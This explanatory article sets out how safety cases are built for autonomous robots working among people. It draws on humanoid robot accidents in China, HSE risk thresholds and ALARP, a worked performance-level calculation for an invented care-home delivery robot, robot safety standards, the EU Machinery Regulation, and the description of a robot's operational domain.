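# Safety cases for autonomous robots working near people: what must be shown and why it is hard

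## What a safety case is and why a robot among people needs one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it, and a regulator, a customer or an independent assessor reads it before the system goes into service. British nuclear sites and offshore platforms have needed safety cases for decades. Engineers now also write them for autonomous robots, which can make decisions without direct human control. These safety cases are harder to write because many of the robots move among people who have not been trained to deal with them and may not notice them.

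### A kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026 a humanoid robot performed martial arts at the Urumqi Botanical Garden's amusement park in Xinjiang, western China. During a spinning kick its foot hit a boy in the stomach, and he crouched in pain. 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), reported that many children were watching from close by with no hard barrier between them and the robot. The boy was not seriously hurt, according to The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026), though his mother complained that staff were slow to react. The robot was probably a G1, a small humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree.

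It is less clear why the kick hit the boy. In Prada (2026), *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, a line under the headline cites engineers as saying that the robot was working "as intended", but the article names no engineer and never returns to the point. The parents said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT en Español. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* leaves the exact cause open, which is the safest reading. It is quite possible that nothing broke, since a kick that runs exactly as programmed can hurt a child who has leaned into its path.

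An earlier accident is better documented. On 12 November 2025 a Unitree robot raised its leg and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face while she was visiting the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, with her kindergarten. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. Local officials told 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News) that the robot was rehearsing for a show that had not yet opened and that staff had misjudged the safe distance (*宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解*, 2026). The museum also cited an operating error. Neither it nor the officials mentioned a defect in the robot.

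China Newsweek also describes an accident in a Chengdu shopping centre in February 2026, when a humanoid robot about 1.6 m tall left its preset path during a show, moved into the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator. In this case the machine or its control does seem to have gone wrong. Repairing every defect of this kind would not have protected the girl in Xiangyang.

### Hazard, risk and the job of the control system

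To distinguish these cases, safety engineers define harm as injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not anything has broken. A robot's fast-moving leg is a hazard when a child is within its reach, even if every motor and sensor is working properly. A robot can also cause harm without touching anyone. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that Hong Kong legislators raised the case of an elderly woman in Macao who went to hospital after a robot startled her.

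Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A barrier around the stage in Urumqi would have made a kick less likely to hit anyone, while a slower routine would have made the kick less forceful. Residual risk is what remains after all such measures, such as the risk to a child who climbs over the barrier. It never reaches zero, so "safe" in a safety case has to mean that the residual risk is low enough by a standard set beforehand.

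A safety function is an action the control system takes to protect people, such as stopping when someone comes too close. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on the control system taking such actions correctly, so it excludes passive protection such as a wall. The G1 carries a depth camera and a 3D lidar, which measures distances with laser light. These sensors would belong to a safety function only if the control system reliably stopped the robot in response to their readings. Unitree asks users to keep "a sufficient safe distance" between the robot and people but gives no figure. An amusement-park manager who spoke to China Newsweek under a false name said that nobody in the business knew what the distance should be or whether an operator needed a licence.

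For ordinary machinery, engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by its performance level, a letter from a to e. The letter depends on how often the function fails dangerously, meaning that the protective action would not happen when someone needed it. The bands below follow Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, which reproduces them from the 2006 edition of the machinery standard ISO 13849-1. The right-hand column converts each rate into running time.

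| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 to about 330,000 hours |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | about 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 10 million to 100 million hours |

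The older edition called this rate a "probability" of dangerous failure per hour, while the revised standard calls it an average frequency. The German accident insurers' association DGUV points out that the new name has no technical effect.

Even a safety function rated level e can leave people unprotected. Suppose a robot's stop function earns that level but depends on a laser scanner that looks for obstacles in a flat plane 20 cm above the floor. If a person's hand lies on the floor, below the plane, the robot will drive over it even though the scanner, wiring and brakes all work. This does not count as a failure in the table, because the control system did everything its designers specified. Their specification was wrong or incomplete. Much of the difficulty with robots among people comes from problems of this kind, which reliability figures do not measure.

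### Claim, argument and evidence

This is one reason to ask for an argument as well as a set of grades. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition under which the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given operating environment. A sound case for a robot on a fenced stage therefore does very little to show that the same robot is safe walking through a shopping centre.

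Every safety case has three parts. The claim is what the reader should come to accept, for example that spectators are safe during a show. The evidence is what the reader can inspect, such as test reports, calculations and records of use. The argument is the reasoning by which the evidence is supposed to establish the claim. Without the argument, the assessor has to guess how the evidence supports the claim.

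Long arguments in prose are hard to check, so many safety engineers draw them. The best-known way is Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN. Its reference is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network. Part of the method comes from Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis at the University of York. A GSN diagram is a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. It uses only a few kinds of box, and Astah's *Model Elements in GSN* lists what each stands for. The example below shows them in a small made-up case for a stage robot like the one in Urumqi, this time with a barrier.

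| Element | Shape | Content in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | G1: The robot does not strike a spectator during the show |
| Context | Rounded box | C1: One 35 kg humanoid, a fixed ten-minute routine, a flat stage, children in the audience |
| Strategy (how the argument divides the goal) | Parallelogram | S1: Argue separately about the routine as programmed and about departures from it |
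| Goal | Rectangle | G2: In the routine as programmed, no part of the robot goes more than 1.5 m from the centre of the stage |
| Goal | Rectangle | G3: If the robot does go further, it stops before it reaches the barrier |
| Solution (a pointer to evidence) | Circle | Sn1, under G2: Motion-capture recording of the full routine |
| Solution | Circle | Sn2, under G3: Report on 200 trials in which testers drove the robot over the limit |
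| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A1: Spectators stay behind the barrier |

Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by" and run from G1 down to S1, from S1 to G2 and G3, and from each of these to its circle. Arrows with hollow heads attach the context and the assumption, which the argument relies on but does not prove. GSN also has a box for a justification, where the author gives the reason for a choice such as the one in S1.

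The strategy in this example covers both accidents. G2 deals with Xiangyang, where a commanded movement caused the harm, and G3 deals with Chengdu. An assessor would still object to parts of it. In GSN an assumption is a statement deliberately left without support, and A1 shouldn't be one when half the audience is six years old. It ought to become a goal, with evidence about the height of the barrier and the staff who watch it. G3 has a subtler problem, because a humanoid falls over if its motors simply lose power, and it may fall towards the audience. The Online Citizen reports that earlier in 2026 another G1 robot lost its balance in front of a crowd, fell, thrashed its limbs and bloodied a man's nose. So the 200 trials need to record where the robot comes to rest and whether it lies still.

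A diagram lets an assessor point to the box that is wrong, and it stops the author from hiding a weak assumption in a long paragraph, though an assessor could raise any of these objections without one.

### From the fence to the corridor

After the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, Britain introduced a licensing system that required nuclear operators to justify the safety of their plants to inspectors. The offshore industry came to safety cases after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. In 1990 Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that the operator of every installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations of 1992 made this law. The reasoning was that a general rulebook cannot foresee how one platform's equipment, people and working habits will combine, but the company that runs the platform can be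 required to find out and defend its conclusions.

Factories instead kept people away from their robots. On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, aged 25, climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts by hand because the automated inventory system was giving trouble. The arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle, which was still running, crushed him from behind. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes his death and two later ones. Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, died in 1981 after he climbed over a safety fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it. In 1984, three weeks after finishing a one-week robotics course, an operator of a die-casting system in the United States crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal, and the back end of the robot crushed him.

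The usual safeguard became a fence with an interlock, a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the gate, and safety standards for industrial robots developed around such measures. The deaths of 1981 and 1984 show that people will get past a fence. Still, a fence makes the safety case simpler. If nobody is inside, it hardly matters for safety what the arm does or how sophisticated its software is, so most of the case can be about the gate and the switch.

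Without a fence around the robot, the safety argument must cover every movement it makes. Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2011), in *Online hazard analysis for autonomous robots*, argued that design and analysis methods inherited from manufacturing do not suit robots in unstructured environments, because a system that must adapt to changing surroundings is too complex for them. In 2011 this was mostly a question for laboratories, but it is now a commercial one. Market researchers cited by China Newsweek put China's robot rental market at about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and expected it to pass 10 billion in 2026, much of it for shows in shopping centres and parks, and even weddings.

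### What makes the argument hard

Nobody can list everything a robot will meet in a place where people live. An engineer can list the objects in a welding cell and tell people not to add others. A corridor in a home has walking frames, visitors' dogs, wet floors, a resident asleep in a chair that was elsewhere yesterday, and unforeseen combinations of these. A safety case has to make a claim about the robot's whole operational domain, meaning the places, people, objects and conditions for which its makers say it is safe, but the evidence can only come from part of that domain.

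Conventional machines also have a human backup, an operator who sees when something odd happens and presses a button. The manager who spoke to China Newsweek puts an operator and a separate safety attendant at every show in his park, and has staff clear the crowd before any large movement. Two people per robot is workable for a ten-minute show, but it defeats the purpose of a machine meant to save labour all day. An autonomous robot has to notice unusual events itself and choose whether to stop, wait or go on. Its makers must show that it will choose well enough in situations they did not anticipate.

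Learned software is also harder to check than conventional software. Unitree describes the G1 as "imitation & reinforcement learning driven", meaning that a program learns its movements by copying examples and being rewarded for success over many trials, instead of following steps that engineers wrote out. Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Developers will not give up these methods, because they are how robots are becoming useful in untidy places. But an assessor who wants to know whether conventional software stops the robot for a child can find the lines of code that do it and trace them to a written requirement. A neural network has no such lines, only a very large number of learned numerical weights, and good behaviour in a thousand tests does not guarantee good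 behaviour in the next, slightly different situation.

### The York guidance and a robot in a care home

SACE, the source of the safety case definition above, is meant to address this systematically. Richard Hawkins wrote it with six colleagues, including Rob Alexander and John McDermid, at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York. The first issue is dated July 2022. Version 1.1, dated 27 July 2026, mainly changes the material on verification. SACE sets out eight stages of work, from describing where the robot will operate to verifying the finished system, and provides a reusable GSN pattern for each stage's part of the safety case.

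Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge the limits of SACE. They assume that somebody has already decided what "sufficiently safe" means, and they leave the assurance of individual machine-learning components to a companion document called AMLAS. The activities in SACE end when the robot goes into service. They are meant to accompany an ordinary safety engineering process, adding what autonomy requires.

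Its stages are easier to follow with an example, so the robot described here and its numbers are invented for illustration. The robot has wheels and one arm, and it carries meals and hot drinks to the 40 residents of a care home. It weighs 60 kg, is 0.6 m wide and has a top speed of 0.8 m/s, a slow walking pace. It works 4,000 hours a year, or about eleven hours a day.

At top speed this robot has about 19 joules of kinetic energy, as much as it would gain by dropping 3 cm. If it hit a healthy adult, it would probably cause only a bruise. An unsteady ninety-year-old resident may fall, and could break her hip. The makers therefore give the robot a safety function that stops it when a person comes too close. If this function reaches performance level d and the robot runs 4,000 hours a year, the stop would fail dangerously once in 250 to 2,500 years on average. A fleet of 1,000 robots would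 have between one such failure every two and a half years and four a year, though only some would happen with a person in the way.

Now a resident steps out of her room, and the robot brakes hard. The tea on its tray spills and scalds the man in the chair beside it, but no failure of the stop is recorded because it worked perfectly.

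## Deciding how safe the robot must be and which rules apply

The York guidance leaves others to decide how safe the care-home robot must be. The robot's makers could set a numerical limit on the risk, promise to reduce the risk as far as is reasonable, compare the robot with the care assistant it replaces, or weigh the harm it prevents against the harm it causes. Each choice leads to a different top claim, and some protect a frail resident much better than others.

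### Choosing the top claim

The most definite option is a limit on individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies in a year because of the activity. The usual figures come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, writing that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the resulting 1992 document defined three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable.

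Risktec, a consultancy, lists the risk thresholds that hazardous industries now generally use. Workers should face no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, and members of the public no more than 1 in 10,000. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for both groups. The worker limit has no deep moral basis; HSE chose it because it was close to the risk that miners, quarry workers, demolition workers and deep-sea fishermen already faced. The limit for the public is ten times stricter because other people impose the risk on them.

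HSE later extended the framework beyond nuclear power. In the foreword to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE reports that respondents to its consultation accepted the framework as universally applicable. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues point out in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry uses the document widely, though their title suggests that industry does not always use it well.

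A care-home resident is a member of the public in her own home. She did not choose the robot, earns nothing from it and cannot easily move out. If each resident's risk of being killed by the robot is 1 in 10,000 a year, a home with 40 residents would see one death every 250 years on average, but a maker that sells to 1,000 such homes has to expect four deaths a year. At 1 in a million, the same 1,000 homes would see one death every 25 years on average. The lower figure is therefore the more sensible ceiling for this robot, though it covers only deaths and not injuries such as a scalded lap.

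The principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, sets a duty rather than a numerical limit on risk. Under British law, a company must take every measure that would reduce a risk unless the cost, time and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test dates from the Court of Appeal's 1949 judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Lidded cups cost almost nothing and would prevent many scalds, so the makers would have to include them. Lowering the robot's top speed from 0.8 to 0.5 m/s would cut its kinetic energy by about 60% and lengthen a 40 m trip from 50 to 80 seconds, so refusing to do this would also be hard to justify. Paying an attendant to walk beside the robot would reduce the risk further, but the makers could reasonably reject this because it would cost more than the robot saves.

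This duty covers burns and broken bones as well as deaths. HSE includes risks to the public in it, and expects companies to deal with reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, including foreseeable behaviour such as a resident grabbing the robot's arm to steady herself. The weakness is that the company pays for safety measures and judges whether they are worth the cost, while the resident bears the risk. If the company valued a death by the years of life lost, few measures to protect a ninety-year-old would seem worth their cost. Inspectors check these judgments when they assess safety cases for hazardous industrial sites, as HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* describes, but a meal-delivery robot gets no such inspection before it enters a care home.

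Families might find it easier to understand a comparison with a human worker, which would require the robot to hurt residents no more often than a care assistant doing the same job. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar benchmark for self-driving cars, the careful and competent human driver. Road-accident records make the comparison feasible for cars, but few care homes know how many hot drinks their assistants spill per thousand served. The standard also depends on whether the robot is compared with an attentive assistant or an average one at the end of a double shift. An assistant who brings lunch may also notice that a resident has not touched her breakfast or is slumped in her chair, so replacing the assistant with a robot that spills tea no more often could still leave the resident worse off.

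The makers could also count the harm that the robot prevents. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took this view in 2017, when it made a positive balance of risks a condition for licensing. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* accepts that people must balance safety against the benefits they would lose by avoiding a risk, but adds that society may also want to control risks that offend its sense of fairness. Suppose the robot frees assistants to help residents to the toilet, which prevents three falls a year, but causes one fall itself. The home has two fewer falls a year, yet the woman whom the robot knocks over may have gained nothing from it, and other people's avoided falls do not compensate her. The benefit also depends on the manager, who may use the saved hours to employ fewer assistants.

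The best top claim for this robot combines a limit on each person's risk with ALARP below that limit. It could read, "For every resident, the risk of death from the robot is below one in a million a year, and the makers have reduced the risks of death, fracture and scalding as low as reasonably practicable." The comparison with an assistant is a useful check on spills, and the balance of harms is relevant to whether the home should have a robot at all. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends that decision makers involve the public alongside their technical analysis. Here that would mean consulting residents and their families before the robot arrives, and letting people keep it out of their rooms.

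### From a yearly risk to failures per hour

An engineer cannot choose a stop function from a yearly risk of death alone, because performance levels are defined by dangerous failures per hour. The table converts the yearly risk into an hourly rate of dangerous failures for the care-home robot, assuming that one dangerous failure in 100 kills somebody.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
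| Deaths allowed in the home per year | 40 residents × 1 in a million | 1 in 25,000 |
| Deaths allowed per hour of operation | 1 in 25,000 ÷ 4,000 hours | 1 in 100 million |
| Dangerous failures allowed per hour | 1 in 100 million ÷ 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |

The permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour is *F* = *rN* / (*Hp*), where *r* is the yearly risk limit for one resident, *N* the number of residents, *H* the operating hours per year and *p* the share of dangerous failures that kill. The result, one dangerous failure per million hours, is at the least strict end of performance level d.

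Nobody has measured *p* for a robot like this. One way to arrive at 1 in 100 is to suppose that the robot hits someone in half the cases when its stop fails, that one collision in five knocks the person over, and that one such fall in ten is fatal. For a resident with a walking frame, perhaps every second collision would cause a fall and one fall in five would be fatal. That raises *p* to 1 in 20. The permitted failure rate moves in proportion:

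| Share of dangerous failures that kill | Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Performance level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | b, at its weak edge |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | d, at its weak edge |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 million | d |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million | e, at its weak edge |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 50 million | e |

A maker who wants a cheaper stop function therefore has an incentive to be optimistic about *p*. An assessor should insist that the safety case support *p* as a separate claim, with evidence such as collision tests and the home's records of falls. The choice of yearly limit matters as much. With HSE's upper limit for the public, 1 in 10,000, and *p* at 1 in 100, the permitted rate is one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, or one every two and a half years for this robot, which is at the least demanding end of level a. HSE's tolerable region for the public therefore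 covers four of the five performance levels, from a to d.

The calculation also assumes the risk is spread evenly over 40 people. If half of it falls on one resident who walks the corridor at every mealtime, her risk is 20 in a million a year, twenty times the limit, although the average is still on target. To bring her risk down to one in a million, the makers have to cut the allowance for the whole home to two in a million a year. With *p* unchanged, this permits one dangerous failure in 20 million hours, which requires level e.

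The stop function should not use up the whole allowance either. The arm and the battery can also hurt people, and hard braking can hurt them even when nothing has failed. If the makers keep nine-tenths of the original allowance for other causes, the limit for the stop becomes one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. A limit on broken bones might add another constraint. If that limit is one fracture per 100,000 resident-years, and one dangerous failure in ten breaks a bone, the permitted rate is one dangerous failure per million hours, the same as the original allowance.

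Level d is therefore a fair starting point for the average resident but probably too weak for the one most at risk. Besides improving the electronics, the makers could make the robot slower and give it a soft front, so that fewer of its failures would kill. Each tenfold reduction in *p* permits ten times as many failures. Showing by test that the robot achieves the chosen failure rate is much harder than choosing it.

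### Which standard covers which robot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) mostly divides its robot safety standards by type of machine and place of use. Its experts first write a working draft, then a committee draft, and later a final draft that national standards bodies vote on before publication. Several relevant standards were still going through this process in June 2026. UL 4600, an American standard, is the only one in the table about the safety case itself.

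| Standard | Robots it covers | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and the cells and applications around them | Published 2025 | Hazards of moving about; use outside industry |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots in personal and commercial use | 2014 edition published; revision at final draft in June 2026 | Industrial and medical robots |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance | Committee draft in June 2026 | Places open to the public |
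| ISO 26058-1 | Other industrial mobile robots | Working draft in June 2026 | Non-industrial places |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Second working draft in June 2026 | Robots already under ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, chiefly vehicles without a driver | Third edition published in 2023 | Sets no acceptable level of risk |

ISO (2025) published the revised part 2 of ISO 10218 in February 2025. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) reports that work on the two parts took nearly eight years. The revised parts state functional safety requirements explicitly, classify robots in a new way, cover cybersecurity, and incorporate an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. BSI, the British standards body, notes that they still do not address the risks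 of mobility. For example, if a manufacturer mounts a compliant arm on a moving base, ISO 10218 has no requirement about the combined machine tipping over.

The care-home robot falls under ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots, which fetch and carry. According to ISO, the revision covers service robots in personal and commercial use, addresses the conditions for physical contact with people and adds material on functional safety. DPS, Albania's standards body, says the revision reached the final-draft stage on 24 July 2025, and it was still there eleven months later. DIN, the German standards body, plans a European and German version.

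It is harder to say which standard covers humanoids that perform in parks and shopping centres. The draft of ISO 25785-1 addresses robots that could become unstable without power, which is the problem with the stage robot's emergency stop in the earlier example. But ISO limits the standard to workplaces where "the public is excluded or restricted from access", and excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled only by an operator. By the parents' account, the robot in Urumqi would be excluded for both reasons. The draft refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for robots in non-industrial places. Work on ISO 25785-1 began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, published by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group.

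Another ISO group is drafting ISO 26058-1 for industrial mobile robots that do not need to balance. This standard, too, excludes non-industrial environments. ISO 25874 could eventually fill some of the gaps, because ISO intends it for requirements that industrial and service robots share, and recognises that service robots may meet people of any age or ability. But it is among the least advanced drafts.

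In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a talk from the standards organisation ASTM, Prather argues that existing standards overlook balance, the emotional influence of humanlike machines and the behaviour of untrained users. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards, which lag behind the technology.

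UL 4600 could help makers avoid omissions of this kind, whatever the robot's shape. It requires a safety case and gives long lists of topics the case must cover, but the maker chooses and justifies the design and the acceptable risk. The makers of the care-home robot could check their case against these lists and use ISO 13482 for specific requirements. They would still have to choose the one-in-a-million limit themselves, because neither standard sets it.

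### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The manufacturer must assess the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and address them in a fixed order: eliminate hazards or minimise risks by design, add protective measures for the risks that remain, and only then warn users about residual risk. A manufacturer that could have fitted a lidded cup therefore cannot rely on a warning label instead.

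Several of the European rule's requirements would apply directly to the care-home robot. Objects the machine holds must not fall or fly off, and the maker must guard against burns from hot material. Measures against contact with moving parts must also take account of psychological stress, which is relevant to people like the woman in Macao whom a robot startled. The requirements are mandatory, but where the state of the art makes their objectives unattainable, the maker must come as close as possible. This resembles ALARP, though the rule does not weigh cost as explicitly.

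The regulation adds duties for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. Such a machine must keep to its defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct it. If software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep the data for a year. It is fairly easy to confine the robot to a corridor, but harder to confine it to a defined task if it uses a vision-language-action model and a resident can ask it to fetch anything.

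For most machines, the manufacturer checks conformity itself, signs a declaration and applies the CE marking. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six higher-risk categories that need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national government has authorised for this work. One category covers safety components that use self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning to perform safety functions, and another covers machines with such systems built in. If a laser scanner and conventional software stop the care-home robot while a neural network only plans its route, the manufacturer can probably do its own assessment. If a learning system recognises people and triggers the stop, a notified body must assess that system.

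It is less certain whether "self-evolving" includes a neural network that stops learning before sale. The regulation's main list of definitions does not include the term. Its ordinary sense suggests a system that keeps changing, but Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, reads it as covering behaviour learned at any time, including before sale. That reading is not binding, but it makes more sense for safety because a fixed network can make the same unexplained mistake as a changing one. A maker who relies on the narrower reading also risks having to repeat the assessment later.

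Until July 2026, such a system would also have come under the technical requirements of the EU's general AI Act. This changed on 27 July, when a late and contested amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect (reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It removes machinery from the part of the AI Act that imposes the full high-risk regime and leaves only a few of the Act's provisions in force for it. In exchange, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

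KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, confirms that the high-risk AI requirements for machinery are to be set only in the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the change is meant to reorganise the duties without abolishing them, but warns that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Makers must meet the regulation's general duties from January 2027, but the new AI requirements may not start until more than eighteen months later.

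Makers would normally rely on harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has recognised. A machine that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. EUROGIP reports that none yet addresses AI under the Machinery Regulation, although makers may use those that the Commission recognises under the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says that until harmonised standards appear, makers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and should also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

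China is at an earlier stage in setting rules for humanoid robots. In August 2026 its industry ministry published a draft guideline that proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, and invited comments until 23 September. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) lists their subjects, including capability tests, unique identifiers for robots, safety governance and ethics. The guideline is a plan for writing standards, so it does not set requirements such as how far children must stay from a robot at an amusement park. Deployment is moving faster. In June the same ministry and the regulator of state assets launched an initiative aiming for regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026 and the capacity to deploy 10,000 units.

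### Safety case, technical file and certificate

British law requires safety cases for nuclear and offshore sites, and a similar document, called a safety report, for the largest chemical sites. No comparable duty applies to a care-home robot in Britain or the European Union, and UL 4600 is voluntary unless a customer or regulator insists on it. Under the Machinery Regulation the maker needs technical documentation, commonly called a technical file, which includes the risk assessment, the design information and the measures taken against each risk. The maker must complete it before sale and keep it for at least ten years, and must give authorities the relevant source code if they need it to check compliance.

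A technical file contains much of the evidence that a safety case would use, but it does not have to include an argument for why that evidence, taken together, shows that 40 particular residents will be safe. A file could be complete, with every test passed, without covering what happens to a cup of tea when the robot brakes at full speed. A safety case with the top claim proposed above would have to cover this, because the claim includes scalding.

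Conforming to a standard does not by itself show that a robot is safe. A standard covers a whole class of robots and mostly addresses known hazards, and the legal presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. An arm and a base that each meet their standards can also create a hazard together that neither has alone, for instance when the base brakes while the arm is stretched out holding a full pot.

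The makers should still use ISO 13482 so that they don't have to rediscover hazards other engineers have already dealt with. In the safety case, a certificate of conformity belongs under the specific claims it supports, such as the reliability of the stop. An assessor could not learn from it which residents sleep in the corridor chairs after lunch, or whose lap is level with the tray.

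## Describing the place of work and finding the hazards

A safety case covers a robot only in the place its makers have described. The makers of the care-home robot therefore have to write down its operational domain precisely enough for an assessor to tell whether a particular corridor, resident or time of day is inside it. Then they have to work out and list the ways the robot could hurt someone there. Nobody writes a requirement or plans a test for a hazard missing from the list, so an omission can easily remain until the robot is in service.

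### Writing the operational domain

The makers should first decide what the robot does on its own. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office delivery robot that relies on a person to load and unload its packages. In the care home, suppose kitchen staff put a cup on the tray, and the robot drives to the resident and sets the cup on her table with its arm. The safety case then has to cover spills at the table, while the kitchen's procedures cover spills during loading.

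The description of the domain might begin like this:

| Element | Inside the domain | Outside the domain | Detail that affects safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floors | Carpet, vinyl and varnished wood, dry or freshly mopped | Stairs, doorsteps higher than 1 cm | Wheels slip on wet vinyl, so the robot needs more room to stop |
| Doors | Hinged and automatic doors, including the glass door to the garden room | The lift | A laser beam can pass through glass |
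| Light | Daylight, ceiling lights, low winter sun at the end of the corridor | Power cuts | Glare can blind a camera |
| People | Residents who are walking, seated, in wheelchairs or on the floor; staff; visitors, including children | Outside contractors at work | Balance, height, speed, ability to step aside |
| Objects | Walking frames, chairs, cleaning trolleys, cables, visitors' dogs | Beds being moved | Thin or overhanging parts may miss the scanner's plane |
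| Times | 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., including meals and visiting hours | Nights, fire alarms | Crowding, and how many staff are nearby |

Makers can start from an existing list, like the one in *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) for a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. It includes things that are easy to forget, such as full-height mirrors, beads spilt on the floor, salty air near the coast and children who play with the robot.

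The "outside" column needs as much care as the rest. The makers can exclude operation during a fire alarm, but an alarm may still go off when the robot is halfway down a corridor. Each exclusion therefore needs something that enforces it, such as a gate at the stairs, or a way for the robot to detect that it has left its domain.

Deciding how finely to divide the entries is harder. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot whose domain lists "doors" without saying what they are made of. A laser scanner may not detect a translucent door, so the robot could drive into something its makers have declared it can handle. For their other example, a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they list children and adults separately because a single entry for "people" would hide differences that affect safety. In a care home, age is probably less useful than mobility. The makers need to know whether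 a person can step out of the way and whether a light knock would make them fall.

Describing the workplace in finer detail multiplies the number of combinations to consider. Five floor surfaces, four kinds of light, six kinds of door, eight kinds of person and five periods of the day give 5 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 5 = 4,800 combinations. Splitting every entry in two raises this to 153,600, far more than a team could discuss. A workable rule is to split an entry only if the robot would sense the two parts differently, harm them differently or need to behave differently towards them. Under this rule, glass and wooden doors would be separate entries, but oak and pine doors would share one.

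### Missed scenarios and changes to the building

The table describes things and conditions, but accidents happen in sequences of events. SACE therefore also calls for operating scenarios, each of which starts with a scene and follows a series of actions. In one example, a robot and a person approach a right-angled bend in a corridor from opposite directions. For the care home, the makers would write scenarios for delivering lunch to a room, meeting a resident on the way, finding the table full and returning with an empty tray.

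The makers will still miss some hazardous scenarios. Suppose a visiting child stands on one side of the corridor, holding the lead of a dog that lies on the other side, so that the lead is stretched between them at shin height. The domain includes children and dogs, and the robot's scanner might well detect both, but the lead is thin and above the scanner's plane. If the robot drives through the gap, it will pull the child over. Every entry in the table is correct, but the makers never considered this scenario, so nothing in the design protects against it. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to keep the unexamined part of the domain as small as possible, and to build a robot that can adapt safely to whatever remains unexamined.

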